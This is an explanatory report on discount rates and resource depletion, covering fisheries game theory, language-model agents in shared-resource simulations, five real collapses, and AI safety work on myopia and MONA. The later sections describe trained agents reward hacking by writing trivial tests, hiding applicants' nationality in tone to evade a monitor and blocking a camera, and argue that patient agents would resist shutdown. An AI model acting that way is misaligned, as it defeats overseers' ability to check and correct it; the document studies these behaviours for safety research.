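where α is between 0 and 1. Each country values its catch on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one. A sole owner would leave a share αγ of the stock each year. Two competing countries leave

αγ / (2 − αγ)

which is always less. A country that leaves a tonne gives up the whole tonne but gets only part of the later benefit, because the other country will catch some of the extra fish.

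The table extends the calculation to more fleets, each with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, and shows where the stock settles. The last column gives the discount rate at which a sole owner would leave the same stock.

| Fleets | Left after harvest | Total yearly catch | Sole owner's equivalent discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 245 t | 250 t | 1% |
| 2 | 108 t | 221 t | 52% |
| 5 | 27 t | 137 t | 205% |
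| 10 | 8 t | 81 t | 460% |

Raising the discount factor γ almost to 1 would add only 3 tonnes to the fish that two fleets leave uncaught. If one fleet discounts at 10% and the other at 1%, the impatient fleet takes 37% of the stock each year and the patient one takes 32%.

Carson and Roth Tran make the same point about unregulated fisheries, where competition makes people act as if they discounted the future extremely steeply. A designer who estimated γ from the logbooks of ten competing fleets might conclude that their owners discount at 460%, when their true rate is 1%. An agent trained with that estimate would overfish even if it controlled the whole fishery.

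### Language models that share a fishery

Agents based on language models don't need an explicit discount factor γ. Their training and instructions determine how much weight they give to future rewards, and several of these agents may draw on the same resource.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, the first test of this kind. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what the others took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses. Two other versions replace the lake with a pasture and a polluted river.

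Of the 15 models tested, GPT-4o did best. Its groups lasted an average of 9.3 months out of 12, and 53% of them lasted the full year. Most models exhausted the resource in the first month. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of groups that lasted the year fell to 33%.

Impatience probably doesn't explain most of these failures. A ton of fish left in the lake becomes two tons a month later, so a sole owner would leave 50 tons at any monthly γ above 0.5. Many of the models seem to have misjudged the effect of their catches. When asked to choose a harvest on their own, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time.

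Piatti and colleagues also told the agents how much they could take before the resource would shrink if everyone did the same. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. The researchers describe this as moral reasoning based on the question "What if everybody does that?", but the agents also no longer had to calculate the limit themselves. Testing a message that gave only the sustainable catch, without mentioning everyone else, would separate the two explanations. Conversation also helped. Without it, agents in the more successful groups overused the resource by 22%.

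*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) rebuilds the GovSim fishery for conventional reinforcement learning, with a monthly discount factor of γ = 0.9. Each agent trained with its method learns which catch would bring it the most reward if every agent took the same amount. The agent updates its estimates only after months in which all the agents' catches happened to match. The agents choose their training catches from a shared sequence of random numbers so that this happens often.

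| Agents | Resource | Months survived | Catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five GPT-4o agents | Average of three | 9.3 | 66 |
| Four GPT-4o agents and a selfish newcomer | Average of three | 6.6 | 35 |
| Five independent learners | Fishery | 1 | 20 |
| Five learners rewarded for the group's average catch | Fishery | 12 | 113 |
| Five Kant-Q agents, separate random choices | Fishery | 5.4 | 50 |
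| Five Kant-Q agents, shared random choices | Fishery | 12 | 120 |

Piatti and colleagues ran the tests in the top two rows, and Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the rest. The independent learners emptied the lake in a month, while the Kant-Q agents sustained it with the same γ. At γ = 0.9, a steady catch of 10 tons a month is worth 100 tons, twice the most that an agent could request at once. But an agent gains nothing by leaving fish that it expects the others to take.

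The learners with a group reward came close to the best total but divided it unequally. Kant-Q also worked with 200 agents. It assumes that every agent uses the method and values a common catch equally, so it doesn't settle a disagreement between a patient owner and an impatient one. It also doesn't detect or punish an agent that cheats.

Punishment can itself harm the group if agents make false reports. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) adapted the fishery so that language-model agents could report each other for breaking sustainable-fishing rules. Under the simplest system, any report removed the accused agent. When half the agents had instructions to win aggressively, false reports removed most of the group within three rounds.

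A better system gave less weight to agents with a record of false reports and penalised each further offence more heavily. On a scale where 1 means removing honest and dishonest agents at random, it scored 1.91 and the simple system scored 0.81.

Agents can also write their own rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents in a GovSim fishery fine each other, transfer fish or expel a member. Self-government raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when the lake couldn't feed all five agents. In a controlled test, proposals to remove a member passed 8% of the time if the agents could see who would be removed, and 55% of the time if the removal was deferred.

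### How patient are language models?

Researchers usually measure a model's time preference by asking it to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. A 2024 study by Goli and Singh found models less patient than people, according to *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026). But *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found the models near the patient end. Four of the models had discount factors above 1, which means a reward counted for more if it came later.

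Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, also found models more patient than people. They used a standard questionnaire and fitted the hyperbolic formula from earlier to the answers, with time in days. The constant k was about 0.013 for the human comparison group and between an eighth and a third of that for the models.

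Even those models would discount the future too steeply to manage a slowly renewing resource. With k = 0.013, a reward a year away keeps 17% of its value. For the models, it keeps roughly 40% to 60%, a first-year discount rate of about 60% to 160%. But the questionnaire involves small sums of money, and a model might discount a fish stock quite differently.

Some models also ignore deadlines. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and told them to judge the outcome within one to five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The small model they studied most closely chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

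Instructions don't reliably change a model's patience either. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models by telling them to be future-oriented or present-oriented, then offering them a few cents now or slightly more in several weeks. Only two, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, changed their choices substantially in the direction they were told to. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. The two responsive models also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. A prompt that describes a drought might therefore make an agent use up its water sooner.

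Step length matters again when a prompt tells a model exactly how patient to be. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) distinguishes the discount factor that a prompt sets for each round of bargaining from how much delay actually harms the person the agent represents. A round between two models takes seconds, while human review and approval may take much longer. An agent told to use γ = 0.9 per round could concede a lot to save a few seconds that don't matter to its owner.

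### Do a model's answers predict its conduct?

An agent that empties a lake may be greedy, impatient or bad at planning, and each fault needs a different remedy. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. Their statistical model estimates how much an agent values its own payoff, other agents' payoffs, equality and the environment. It also estimates the agent's discount factor and how often the agent considers only the next step.

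In one study, language models took 15 standard preference tests and played three games, one of which involved a shared resource. Preferences estimated from the tests didn't consistently predict behaviour in the games, but a statistical model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. Watching an agent manage one simulated resource may therefore be a better guide than a questionnaire to how it will manage another. The tests covered concern for others and for the environment, so they don't show whether a measured discount rate predicts an agent's harvests.

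A model's stated preferences can be consistent without matching its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted preference rankings for seven models. The rankings predicted 94% of the models' other stated choices, but the paper reports a gap between those preferences and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) notes that most studies never make models face the consequences of their choices. In its own tests, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose.

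A similar test of patience would be to give a model the questionnaire and then put it in charge of a simulated stock. The GovSim fishery would be a poor choice because its fish double every month, which makes almost any discount rate favour the same catch. The slow stock with no fishing costs would work better, because a manager who discounts at 2% a year would conserve it and one who discounts at 60% would empty it. The harvest would then show whether the model's behaviour matched its answers.

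## Did short time preferences cause past resource collapses?

When a fish stock collapses or a lake dries up, people often blame short-sighted managers. A designer might conclude that a higher γ would have prevented the disaster. But at least four different faults can ruin a resource, and a higher γ corrects only the first:

- Heavy discounting: the managers knew roughly what they would lose later and chose the benefit now.
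- A wrong model: they meant to keep the resource but misjudged its size or how fast it renews.
- Competition: no user gained by holding back, because others would take whatever was left.
- Political delay: people knew that use had to fall, but nobody with the power to cut it did so in time.

We can test whether heavy discounting caused a collapse by asking whether managers with the same beliefs and powers but a lower discount rate would have decided differently.

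### Northern cod

Fleets caught about 250,000 tonnes of cod a year off Newfoundland and Labrador in the century before 1950, with no obvious sign of decline. Trawlers then began to fish the spawning shoals offshore (Harris, 1990, *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*). The catch reached 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and the stock collapsed. In 1977 Canada took control of the sea out to 200 nautical miles and set out to rebuild the stock.

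The plan to rebuild the northern cod stock accepted smaller catches in the short term to allow larger ones later. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a background paper for Canada's parliament, reports that the plan's target meant catching about 16% of the fishable stock each year. The stock grew, and in 1982 a government task force projected a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987.

By late 1988, new data and better methods showed that the true rate of fishing since 1977 had been at least double the target. Harris, who led an independent review panel, estimated the instantaneous fishing mortality rate at 0.45 or higher. With the usual allowance for natural deaths, that means boats were catching about a third of the fish each year instead of the intended sixth. Several good years for young fish had hidden the error. The scientists also relied partly on trawlers' catch rates, which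 can stay high while a stock shrinks, because boats improve and fish gather to spawn. Small-boat fishermen near the coast had been catching less and doubted the official figures, but the scientists were committed to the idea that the plan was working.

The main fault up to 1988 was therefore a wrong model. Managers who believed they were taking a sixth of the stock would have made the same mistake at any discount rate.

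The next three years are harder to judge. In January 1989 government scientists advised that meeting the target would require a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The minister set it at 235,000 to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". A year later the panel called for an immediate cut in fishing. The government accepted most of its advice but refused to reduce the 1990 quota any further. Emery reports that the spawning stock fell from about 400,000 tonnes in 1988 to between 72,000 and 110,000 by 1992. The government closed the fishery that July, initially for two years.

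Between 1989 and 1991, fleets caught about 247,000 tonnes more than a quota of 125,000 tonnes a year would have allowed. Suppose the lower quota would have saved the fishery, and the closure reduced catches by 125,000 tonnes a year from 1993 to 2023. A minister who knew this would have needed a discount rate above about 28% to justify the higher catches. But if the minister saw only a one-in-ten chance that the lower quota would prevent a collapse, any rate above 2.6% would justify them. We therefore can't infer the minister's time preference from the decision without knowing what the minister believed.

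Competition from foreign fleets made things worse. Only about 3% to 5% of the stock was usually outside Canada's fishing zone, but by Canadian estimates foreign fleets caught 48,900 tonnes there in 1991, more than a quarter of that year's total catch.

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Fisheries and Oceans concluded in *Northern cod* (2005) that overfishing caused the collapse and that mismanagement was the major factor in the overfishing. The committee also noted that earlier reports had found several causes and divided the blame among fishermen, processors, scientists, managers and politicians.

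Natural causes also contributed to the collapse. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that the rate of natural deaths peaked around 1992 to 1994, when only about 8% of the older fish would have survived a year even without fishing. The water was extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. A quota of 125,000 tonnes might not have been low enough to prevent the cod's collapse.

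The closure lasted until 2024. Fisheries and Oceans Canada now estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a 70% chance that it is in the "healthy zone", which starts at 80% of the stock that would give the maximum sustainable yield. The department has allowed catches of 21,317 tonnes in the first season after reopening and 42,867 tonnes in the second.

People disagree about how healthy the cod stock is. The department has lowered its estimate of the stock size that would give the maximum yield, and acknowledges that this improved the cod's status by more than the change in biomass justifies. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* attributes the new status largely to changed benchmarks and an upward revision of the stock estimate, while the fishing union FFAW-Unifor welcomed the result in *Northern Cod Assessment Shows Stock in Healthy Zone* (2026).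 The department estimates that the stock has grown by 60% since 2024, but its model leaves out tagging data from 2020 onwards because those data conflicted with the surveys and reported catches.

The assessment projects only three years ahead, and the department has not set a target stock size. If fleets caught twice the 2025 limit each year, the stock would have a 53% chance of being smaller in 2029 than in 2026.

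### The Aral Sea

The Aral Sea, in Soviet Central Asia, covered about 68,000 square kilometres in 1960 and was the world's fourth-largest lake. Soviet planners irrigated cotton and other crops with more and more water diverted from the two rivers that fed the lake. The fishery, which had landed over 40,000 tonnes a year, closed in the early 1980s.

Soviet planning ran in five-year cycles, but the engineers could predict much further ahead. In 1964 Aleksandr Asarin, of the state institute that designed dams and canals, pointed out that the Aral Sea was doomed. The geographer Philip Micklin reported in *Science* in 1988 that many specialists had expected the sea to shrink and thought the loss worthwhile, because a cubic metre of river water earned far more when used for irrigation than when left to flow into the sea.

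This is the clearest of the five cases of people knowingly giving up a resource, but it doesn't show that they discounted heavily. Suppose irrigation earns 100 a year from the start, and losing the sea costs a fixed amount each year from year 20 onwards. The diversion is worthwhile if the yearly loss is below 100 with no discounting, below 149 at a 2% discount rate, or below 387 at 7%. The planners valued the sea less than the crops, so they would have approved the diversion at any discount rate, including zero.

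They erred by comparing crops with fish and shipping while mostly dismissing the wider damage. Some expected a hard salt crust to seal the exposed seabed, but winds carried salt and toxic dust from it over farms and towns, where people's health suffered. If that damage and the lost fishery together cost between one and four times what the crops earned, the discount rate would have mattered after all.

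Competition for water explains little of the Aral Sea's decline before 1991, because the Soviet Union controlled both rivers that fed it. The delay in responding to the damage explains more. Officials kept expanding irrigation after the damage was obvious, partly because they hoped to bring in water from Siberian rivers. The government cancelled that scheme in 1986.

The sea has since split into separate lakes that together cover roughly a tenth of its original area. In 2005 Kazakhstan completed a dam that keeps the Syr Darya's water in the small northern part. The water level there rose within months, and commercial fishing returned. Most of the southern part is now desert, and its eastern basin dried out completely in 2014.

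### The High Plains aquifer

The High Plains aquifer, whose main part is the Ogallala, lies under eight US states from South Dakota to Texas. Farmers began to pump it heavily around 1950. The US Geological Survey estimated that by 2015 the aquifer had lost about 273 million acre-feet, or roughly 9% of its water. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.) The losses are concentrated in Texas and Kansas, while much of Nebraska has lost little.

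*Multi-Agent System for Groundwater Depletion Using Game Theory* (Huang, Janovsky and colleagues, 2016) bases its groundwater outlook on 2013 projections for Kansas. Recharge there replaces only 15% of what people pump, so users would have to pump about 85% less to stop the aquifer's decline. If emptied, the aquifer would take 500 to 1,300 years to refill.

State and local regulators accepted this decline and set its pace. From the 1960s, Colorado refused new wells where pumping would use up more than 40% of the local water in 25 years. Districts in the Texas Panhandle later set a goal of having half their water left after 50 years.

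These targets are consistent with ordinary discount rates. Suppose a manager values every doubling of water use equally, as in the model of competing fishing fleets, and ignores pumping costs and the small recharge. The best plan is then to pump a share 1−γ of the remaining water each year. At a discount rate of 2%, this plan uses up about 40% of the water in 25 years, as Colorado's limit allowed. At 1.4%, it uses up half in 50 years, as in Texas. The rules therefore don't show an unusual disregard for the future, though whether later farmers deserve more than that is a moral question.

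Individual farmers face a different problem, because water flows between neighbours' wells. Huang and colleagues simulated five adjoining Kansas farms whose owners chose crops to maximise their own profit. None had a reason to save water for later, and together they overused it. In the simulation, a shared limit on pumping slightly raised the group's total earnings.

Kansas has allowed groups of irrigators to adopt legally binding limits on their water use since 2012. The economists Krystal Drysdale and Nathan Hendricks found that the first such group cut its water use by about 26%, mostly by putting less water on each field. Each farmer could save water knowing that the neighbours had to do the same, so the group cut back without its members becoming more patient.

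Officials have measured falling water levels for decades, so ignorance does not explain the recent decline. The Kansas Water Authority, which advises the state government, voted only in December 2022 that planned depletion no longer served the state's interest.

### The Colorado River

Seven US states divided the Colorado River's water in a 1922 compact. The compact has no end date, so its planning horizon was indefinite. It allocated 7.5 million acre-feet (MAF) a year to the upstream states and the same amount to the downstream states. In a 1944 treaty, the United States promised Mexico another 1.5 MAF a year, which brought the total to 16.5 MAF.

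The negotiators assumed that the river carried 16.4 million acre-feet a year at Lee Ferry, the point that separates the two groups of states. According to Eos' *Fixing the Flawed Colorado River Compact*, they took measurements from a dam about 1,000 kilometres downstream, subtracted the flow of one large tributary, and assumed that inflow from the other tributaries in between equalled losses to evaporation.

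Eugene La Rue, a government hydrologist who had surveyed the river for years, had already made a better estimate. He used upstream gauges to calculate an average of 15.0 MAF for 1895 to 1920. He wrote to Herbert Hoover, who chaired the negotiations, and Hoover replied with a thank-you note. The negotiators' higher figure meant more water for every state and made agreement easier. Tree rings later showed that the measured years were among the wettest in centuries.

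Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) reports that the river's natural flow has been 21% below the twentieth-century average this century, and 32% below it over the last seven years, at 10.3 MAF a year. These numbers imply a twentieth-century average of about 15.1 MAF a year, very close to La Rue's estimate.

A lower discount rate would not have helped when the Colorado River Compact was signed in 1922, because the river's assumed flow of 16.4 million acre-feet (MAF) a year could supply the states' 15 MAF indefinitely, with 1.4 MAF left over. The compact also requires the upstream states to let 75 MAF through in every ten-year period, which evens out wet and dry years but does not protect against a long-term decline in flow.

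The Colorado River's two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, were almost full in 1999. *Colorado River Basin Storage Continues Slide Toward System Crash* (Castle, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March 2023 the reservoirs held 27% as much usable water as in 1999. The states and the federal government responded to the decline with a series of agreements, including rules in 2007 and a drought plan in 2019. The Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) acknowledges that none of them was enough to stop it. By August 2026 the two reservoirs together held 12.5 million acre-feet, less than the yearly amount promised to the states and Mexico.

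Optimistic forecasts are still part of the problem. The government's two-year forecasts rely on river flows from 1991 to 2020. The river should fall below the low forecast for the coming year only one time in ten, but Castle and colleagues point out that five of the last ten years were drier than that forecast. They calculate that a year as dry as 2025 would leave a gap of 2.59 million acre-feet between supply and use, even if everyone used as little as they ever have this century. That is over 40% of the water they expected managers to be able to realistically use at the end of September.

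Many of the old rules expire in 2026, and the seven states could not agree on replacements. The Department of the Interior therefore adopted a ten-year framework under which it will normally issue new rules every two years. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026) sets out the first set of rules, which cut deliveries to the downstream states by 1.25 million acre-feet in both 2027 and 2028. Nevada went to court, and Arizona joined the case in October (Myskow, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government’s Plan for the Colorado River*, 2026). Arizona argues that the plan would devastate its economy.

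Two years is a short horizon for a river in long-term decline, but frequent revision limits the harm from a wrong forecast like the one used to fix shares permanently in the compact. However, every revision also reopens the argument about who should take the cuts.

The new rules also expand a system of accounts that lets users store saved water in Lake Mead and claim it later, within limits. A farmer or city that saves water this way doesn't lose it to a neighbour, so even an impatient user has some reason to save.

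### Hydropower in Brazil

Brazil got nearly 90% of its electricity from hydropower in 2000. The grid operator's long-term model plans five years ahead in monthly steps and adds another five years to supply the end value.

By the end of the 2001 wet season, the main reservoirs in the southeast were only about a third full. From June 2001 to February 2002 the government rationed electricity across much of the country, and most households had to cut their use by 20%.

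In July 2001, an official inquiry led by Jerson Kelman, then head of the national water agency, found that poor rainfall alone would not have forced rationing. New power stations and transmission lines were late or had never been started, and the agencies responsible had not passed warnings on effectively.

Heavy discounting can't explain much of this. A published version of the Brazilian planning problem uses a rate of 12% a year, which is high for public planning. But at 12%, a shortage one year away still counts 89% as much as one today, compared with 98% at a rate of 2%. The lower rate would therefore have made stored water only about 10% more valuable.

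A late power station can have a far larger effect. In the earlier two-season example, the utility saved 30 GWh of water worth an average of $240 per megawatt-hour instead of selling it at $60. Suppose the planner expects a new gas plant to supply another 30 GWh by winter. Saved water would then only replace gas at $50, so even a planner who didn't discount at all would sell all the water in summer. If the plant is late and the winter is dry, the utility runs 30 GWh short.

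Allowing for delays would prevent it. With a probability p that the plant is late, the saved water is worth

50 + 0.2 × p × 950

dollars per megawatt-hour, which exceeds the market price once p is above about 5%.

After the crisis, Brazil planned more cautiously. It first set minimum reservoir levels, below which it ran gas and other thermal plants more. In 2013 it built risk aversion into the model by giving 25% of the weight to the average cost of the worst half of outcomes and 75% to the overall average. In the two-season example, this would raise the dry winter's weight from 20% to 25% and the value of the first 30 GWh from $240 to about $288.

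In 2021, after the lowest inflows in 91 years of records, the southeastern reservoirs fell to about 17% full. Brazil avoided rationing because it had more wind, thermal and transmission capacity by then and paid heavily for thermal power and imports. Operators had started running extra thermal plants in late 2020, before the model's cost calculations justified it, so the risk-averse model had still undervalued the water. The planners later changed how the model simulates inflows, to allow for longer droughts, and in 2025 they made it more cautious again.

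### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Planning horizon | Heavy discounting | Wrong model | Competition | Political delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern cod | Yearly quotas within a long rebuilding plan | Possible from 1989 to 1991 | Main cause before 1989 | Some, from foreign fleets | Strong after 1989 |
| Aral Sea | Five-year plans, with the decline foreseen | Not needed to explain it | Right about the water, wrong about the damage | Little before 1991 | Strong |
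| High Plains | 25 to 50 years in official rules | Ordinary rates fit the rules | Minor | Strong | Strong |
| Colorado River | No end date in 1922, two years now | No sign of it | Strong | Strong | Strong since 2000 |
| Brazil, 2001 | Five years, plus five more | Small effect | Strong | Little | Strong, in building new capacity |

Managers in the Aral basin and on the High Plains knowingly accepted future depletion, though neither decision required a high discount rate. The plans made in Canada before 1989, on the Colorado River in 1922 and in Brazil before 2001 would have preserved the resource if the forecasts behind them had been right.

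### Faults an automated manager would share

An AI agent could repeat these forecasting errors. An agent trained on the Colorado River's twentieth-century flows would learn to manage about 15 MAF a year, but could then be used when the river carries only 10. Raising γ would make the agent plan further ahead without correcting its estimate of the flow. Designers can turn these cases into tests by cutting the inflows by a third, doubling the true rate of fishing, or delaying the new power station, and checking whether the agent detects the change in time.

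The agent would also ignore whatever its reward leaves out, as the Soviet planners ignored dust and salt. The cod benchmarks suggest that an agent rewarded for keeping a stock in the "healthy zone" could also receive more reward because someone lowered the zone's boundary, even if the stock had not grown. Rewarding it for the estimated tonnage would avoid this, although errors in the estimate would remain.

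Farms and fleets would still compete if each had its own AI agent. Binding pumping limits and accounts that credit users for saved water should work for agents much as they do for people, because they change what a user gains by waiting.

Political delay depends much more on human institutions. An agent does not stand for election and would not keep a quota high to protect jobs unless its reward included jobs. But if it only gave advice, a minister could still set a quota of 235,000 tonnes when the agent recommended 125,000. An agent also could not settle who should lose water from the Colorado River, because that depends on treaties, court rulings and the rights of Native American tribes, who took no part in the 1922 talks.

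Giving the agent the final decision would remove the delay, but it would also remove a chance to catch the agent's mistakes. In the 1980s the coastal fishermen were right about the cod when the official model was wrong. Harris thought their doubts might have served as a warning if the scientists had been less attached to their plan. An agent that learned only from trawler catch rates and research surveys would not receive such a warning, so someone would need the authority to act on it.

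## Is an agent with a short horizon safer?

People can correct an automated manager's mistakes only while they can still overrule it, retrain it or switch it off. Some AI safety researchers worry that a capable agent with long-term goals would have a reason to prevent such correction, because it would receive no rewards after a shutdown. They see a short horizon as a possible safeguard, although it can also lead the agent to empty a fishery.

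### Four meanings of myopia

Researchers call an agent myopic if it has any of four properties:

- A short-sighted objective: the agent's goal gives later rewards little or no weight. Rawat's fishery agent with γ = 0 had such a goal.
- Training without later outcomes: the algorithm scores each decision when the agent makes it, and never adjusts the score once the results come in. The score can still include a person's forecast of the distant future.
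- Shallow planning: the agent searches only a few steps ahead each time it acts.
- Indifference to later episodes: the agent may plan patiently until its current episode ends, but does nothing to improve the next one.

An agent can have one of these properties without the others. A hydropower scheduler that plans only one day ahead can still have an objective that accounts for the next drought, if it places a value on the water left in the reservoir. An agent trained on 30-year episodes may conserve a fish stock for decades and then catch all the remaining fish in year 30, if its reward doesn't count anything after the episode ends.

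*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a game that tests whether an agent is indifferent to later episodes. If the agent presses a button, it gains 1 point in the current episode and loses 10 in the next. An indifferent agent presses the button every time. Safety researchers want the agent to press it, because an agent that gives up points now for more points later might also behave well during training in order to pursue some other goal afterwards. A fishery manager wants an agent that doesn't press it, because catching 1 more tonne now and losing 10 next year is overfishing.

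### The safety argument

The case for short horizons has four premises:

1. Resources and influence help an agent achieve almost any goal, and so does protection from shutdown.
2. These advantages cost something at first and pay off later.
3. An agent that ignores late payoffs has no reason to bear the cost.
4. Designers can build or train an agent that really does ignore them.

Theorists call the first premise instrumental convergence. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists self-preservation, keeping one's current goals and acquiring resources among the aims that capable agents might share, whatever their final goals. A fishing agent and a chess program have different goals, but neither can pursue its goal after someone switches it off.

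In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues applied the second premise to tampering. They pointed out that an agent that maximises only the current step's reward is less likely to manipulate that reward, since manipulation may take several steps to yield more reward. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under some innocuous-looking assumptions, patient agents will make sacrifices now to influence whether people press a shutdown button.

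Suppose people are about to switch off an agent that would otherwise receive a reward of 1 at every later step, and the agent can prevent this by giving up a reward of 5 now. The later rewards have a present value of γ/(1−γ), so the agent gains by resisting if γ is above 5/6, or about 0.833. In the earlier example, the agent gained by resting a worn-out field only if γ was above 0.893. Any γ high enough to make the agent rest that field would therefore also make it resist shutdown. Lowering γ discourages both actions, because discounting depends on when a benefit arrives, not on whether people would approve of it.

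The second premise doesn't always hold, since some kinds of power bring rewards quickly. At the same γ, an agent that acts more often has a shorter horizon in real time, but it may also need much less time to do harm. Designers have to compare the horizon with the time the agent would need to gain power, not with what people consider long-term.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Koen Holtman, 2021) builds the third premise into a design called the short time horizon agent. The agent can act indefinitely, but each of its plans covers only a fixed number of steps. The halibut model used the same rolling horizon for a different purpose. A benefit beyond the last planned step can't affect the agent's current action, however large it is, whereas a low γ only reduces the weight given to that benefit.

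*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments stop developers from building long-term planning agents with dangerous capabilities, partly because such an agent might recognise a safety test and behave well until the test ended. A program that only sets the quota for one lake has no such capabilities, so this proposal wouldn't prevent its designer from using a long horizon.

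### Training on approval instead of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to train agents that make useful long-term choices without learning from long-term results. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent learns to pick the action with the highest

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later on. The overseer can be a person or another AI model. In a fishery, an official could score each proposed quota by its expected later effects, and the algorithm would never use later catches to revise that score. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add up the later catches instead.

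MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through an undesired strategy that takes at least two coordinated steps. For example, a fishery agent might set quotas that distort the survey data, then earn more in later years because the stock is overestimated. With MONA, the later gain doesn't reinforce the earlier quotas.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that an ordinarily trained agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer.

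### Coding tests and loan decisions

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on short programming problems. The model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The researchers told the model to program badly at first, so that training had something to improve.

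After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent was cheating. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later it wrote code that always gave the same answer. The MONA agent sorted the list properly. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents had lower training scores but did better on high-quality tests they hadn't seen.

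In the second experiment, the model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

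The ordinarily trained agents scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. They described applicants of one nationality more negatively and then based their decisions on the tone of those descriptions. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, these agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. The researchers ran each method five times.

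In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinarily trained agent still hid the information in its tone. The monitor's penalty therefore didn't cause the concealment. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The researchers also tried basing approval on results. A frozen copy of the model made a loan decision from each summary, and the outcome of that decision set the summary's approval score. The agents went back to encoding nationality. An official who waited for next year's fish survey before approving this year's quota could bring back the same problem.

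### Later tests of MONA

A third experiment used a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score twice. Agents with longer optimisation horizons blocked the camera more often. When the approval scores contained random errors, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task, but at some horizons they still performed well without cheating.

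*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal approval scores with scores from simple trained classifiers. The table compares the best agents trained on these scores with the original agents.

| Training | Cheats | Does the task as intended | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | About 88% |

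The top two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they aren't an independent repeat of the experiment. The agent in the bottom row had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of Heath's settings had a single run. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. The result does show that good approval scores are hard to replace.

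Farquhar and colleagues also tried to test collusion between two bidding agents. The result was inconclusive, because ordinary training didn't produce stable collusion either.

### No guarantee

MONA removes one incentive to cheat, but Farquhar and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent may take the first step of a harmful plan because that step scores well, and the rest of the plan may then fall within its short horizon. A longer horizon also doesn't always earn more total reward. In one of their examples, an agent that optimises one step earns the maximum of 91, while an agent that optimises two steps gets −91.

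The method also can't prevent harm that takes only one step. In the coding task, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Setting a yearly fishing quota is also a single step, and one very large quota can destroy a fish stock. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step small enough for people to evaluate accurately.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" proposes MONA for future AI systems whose plans people might not understand. It doesn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because people could usually detect and fix their reward hacking.

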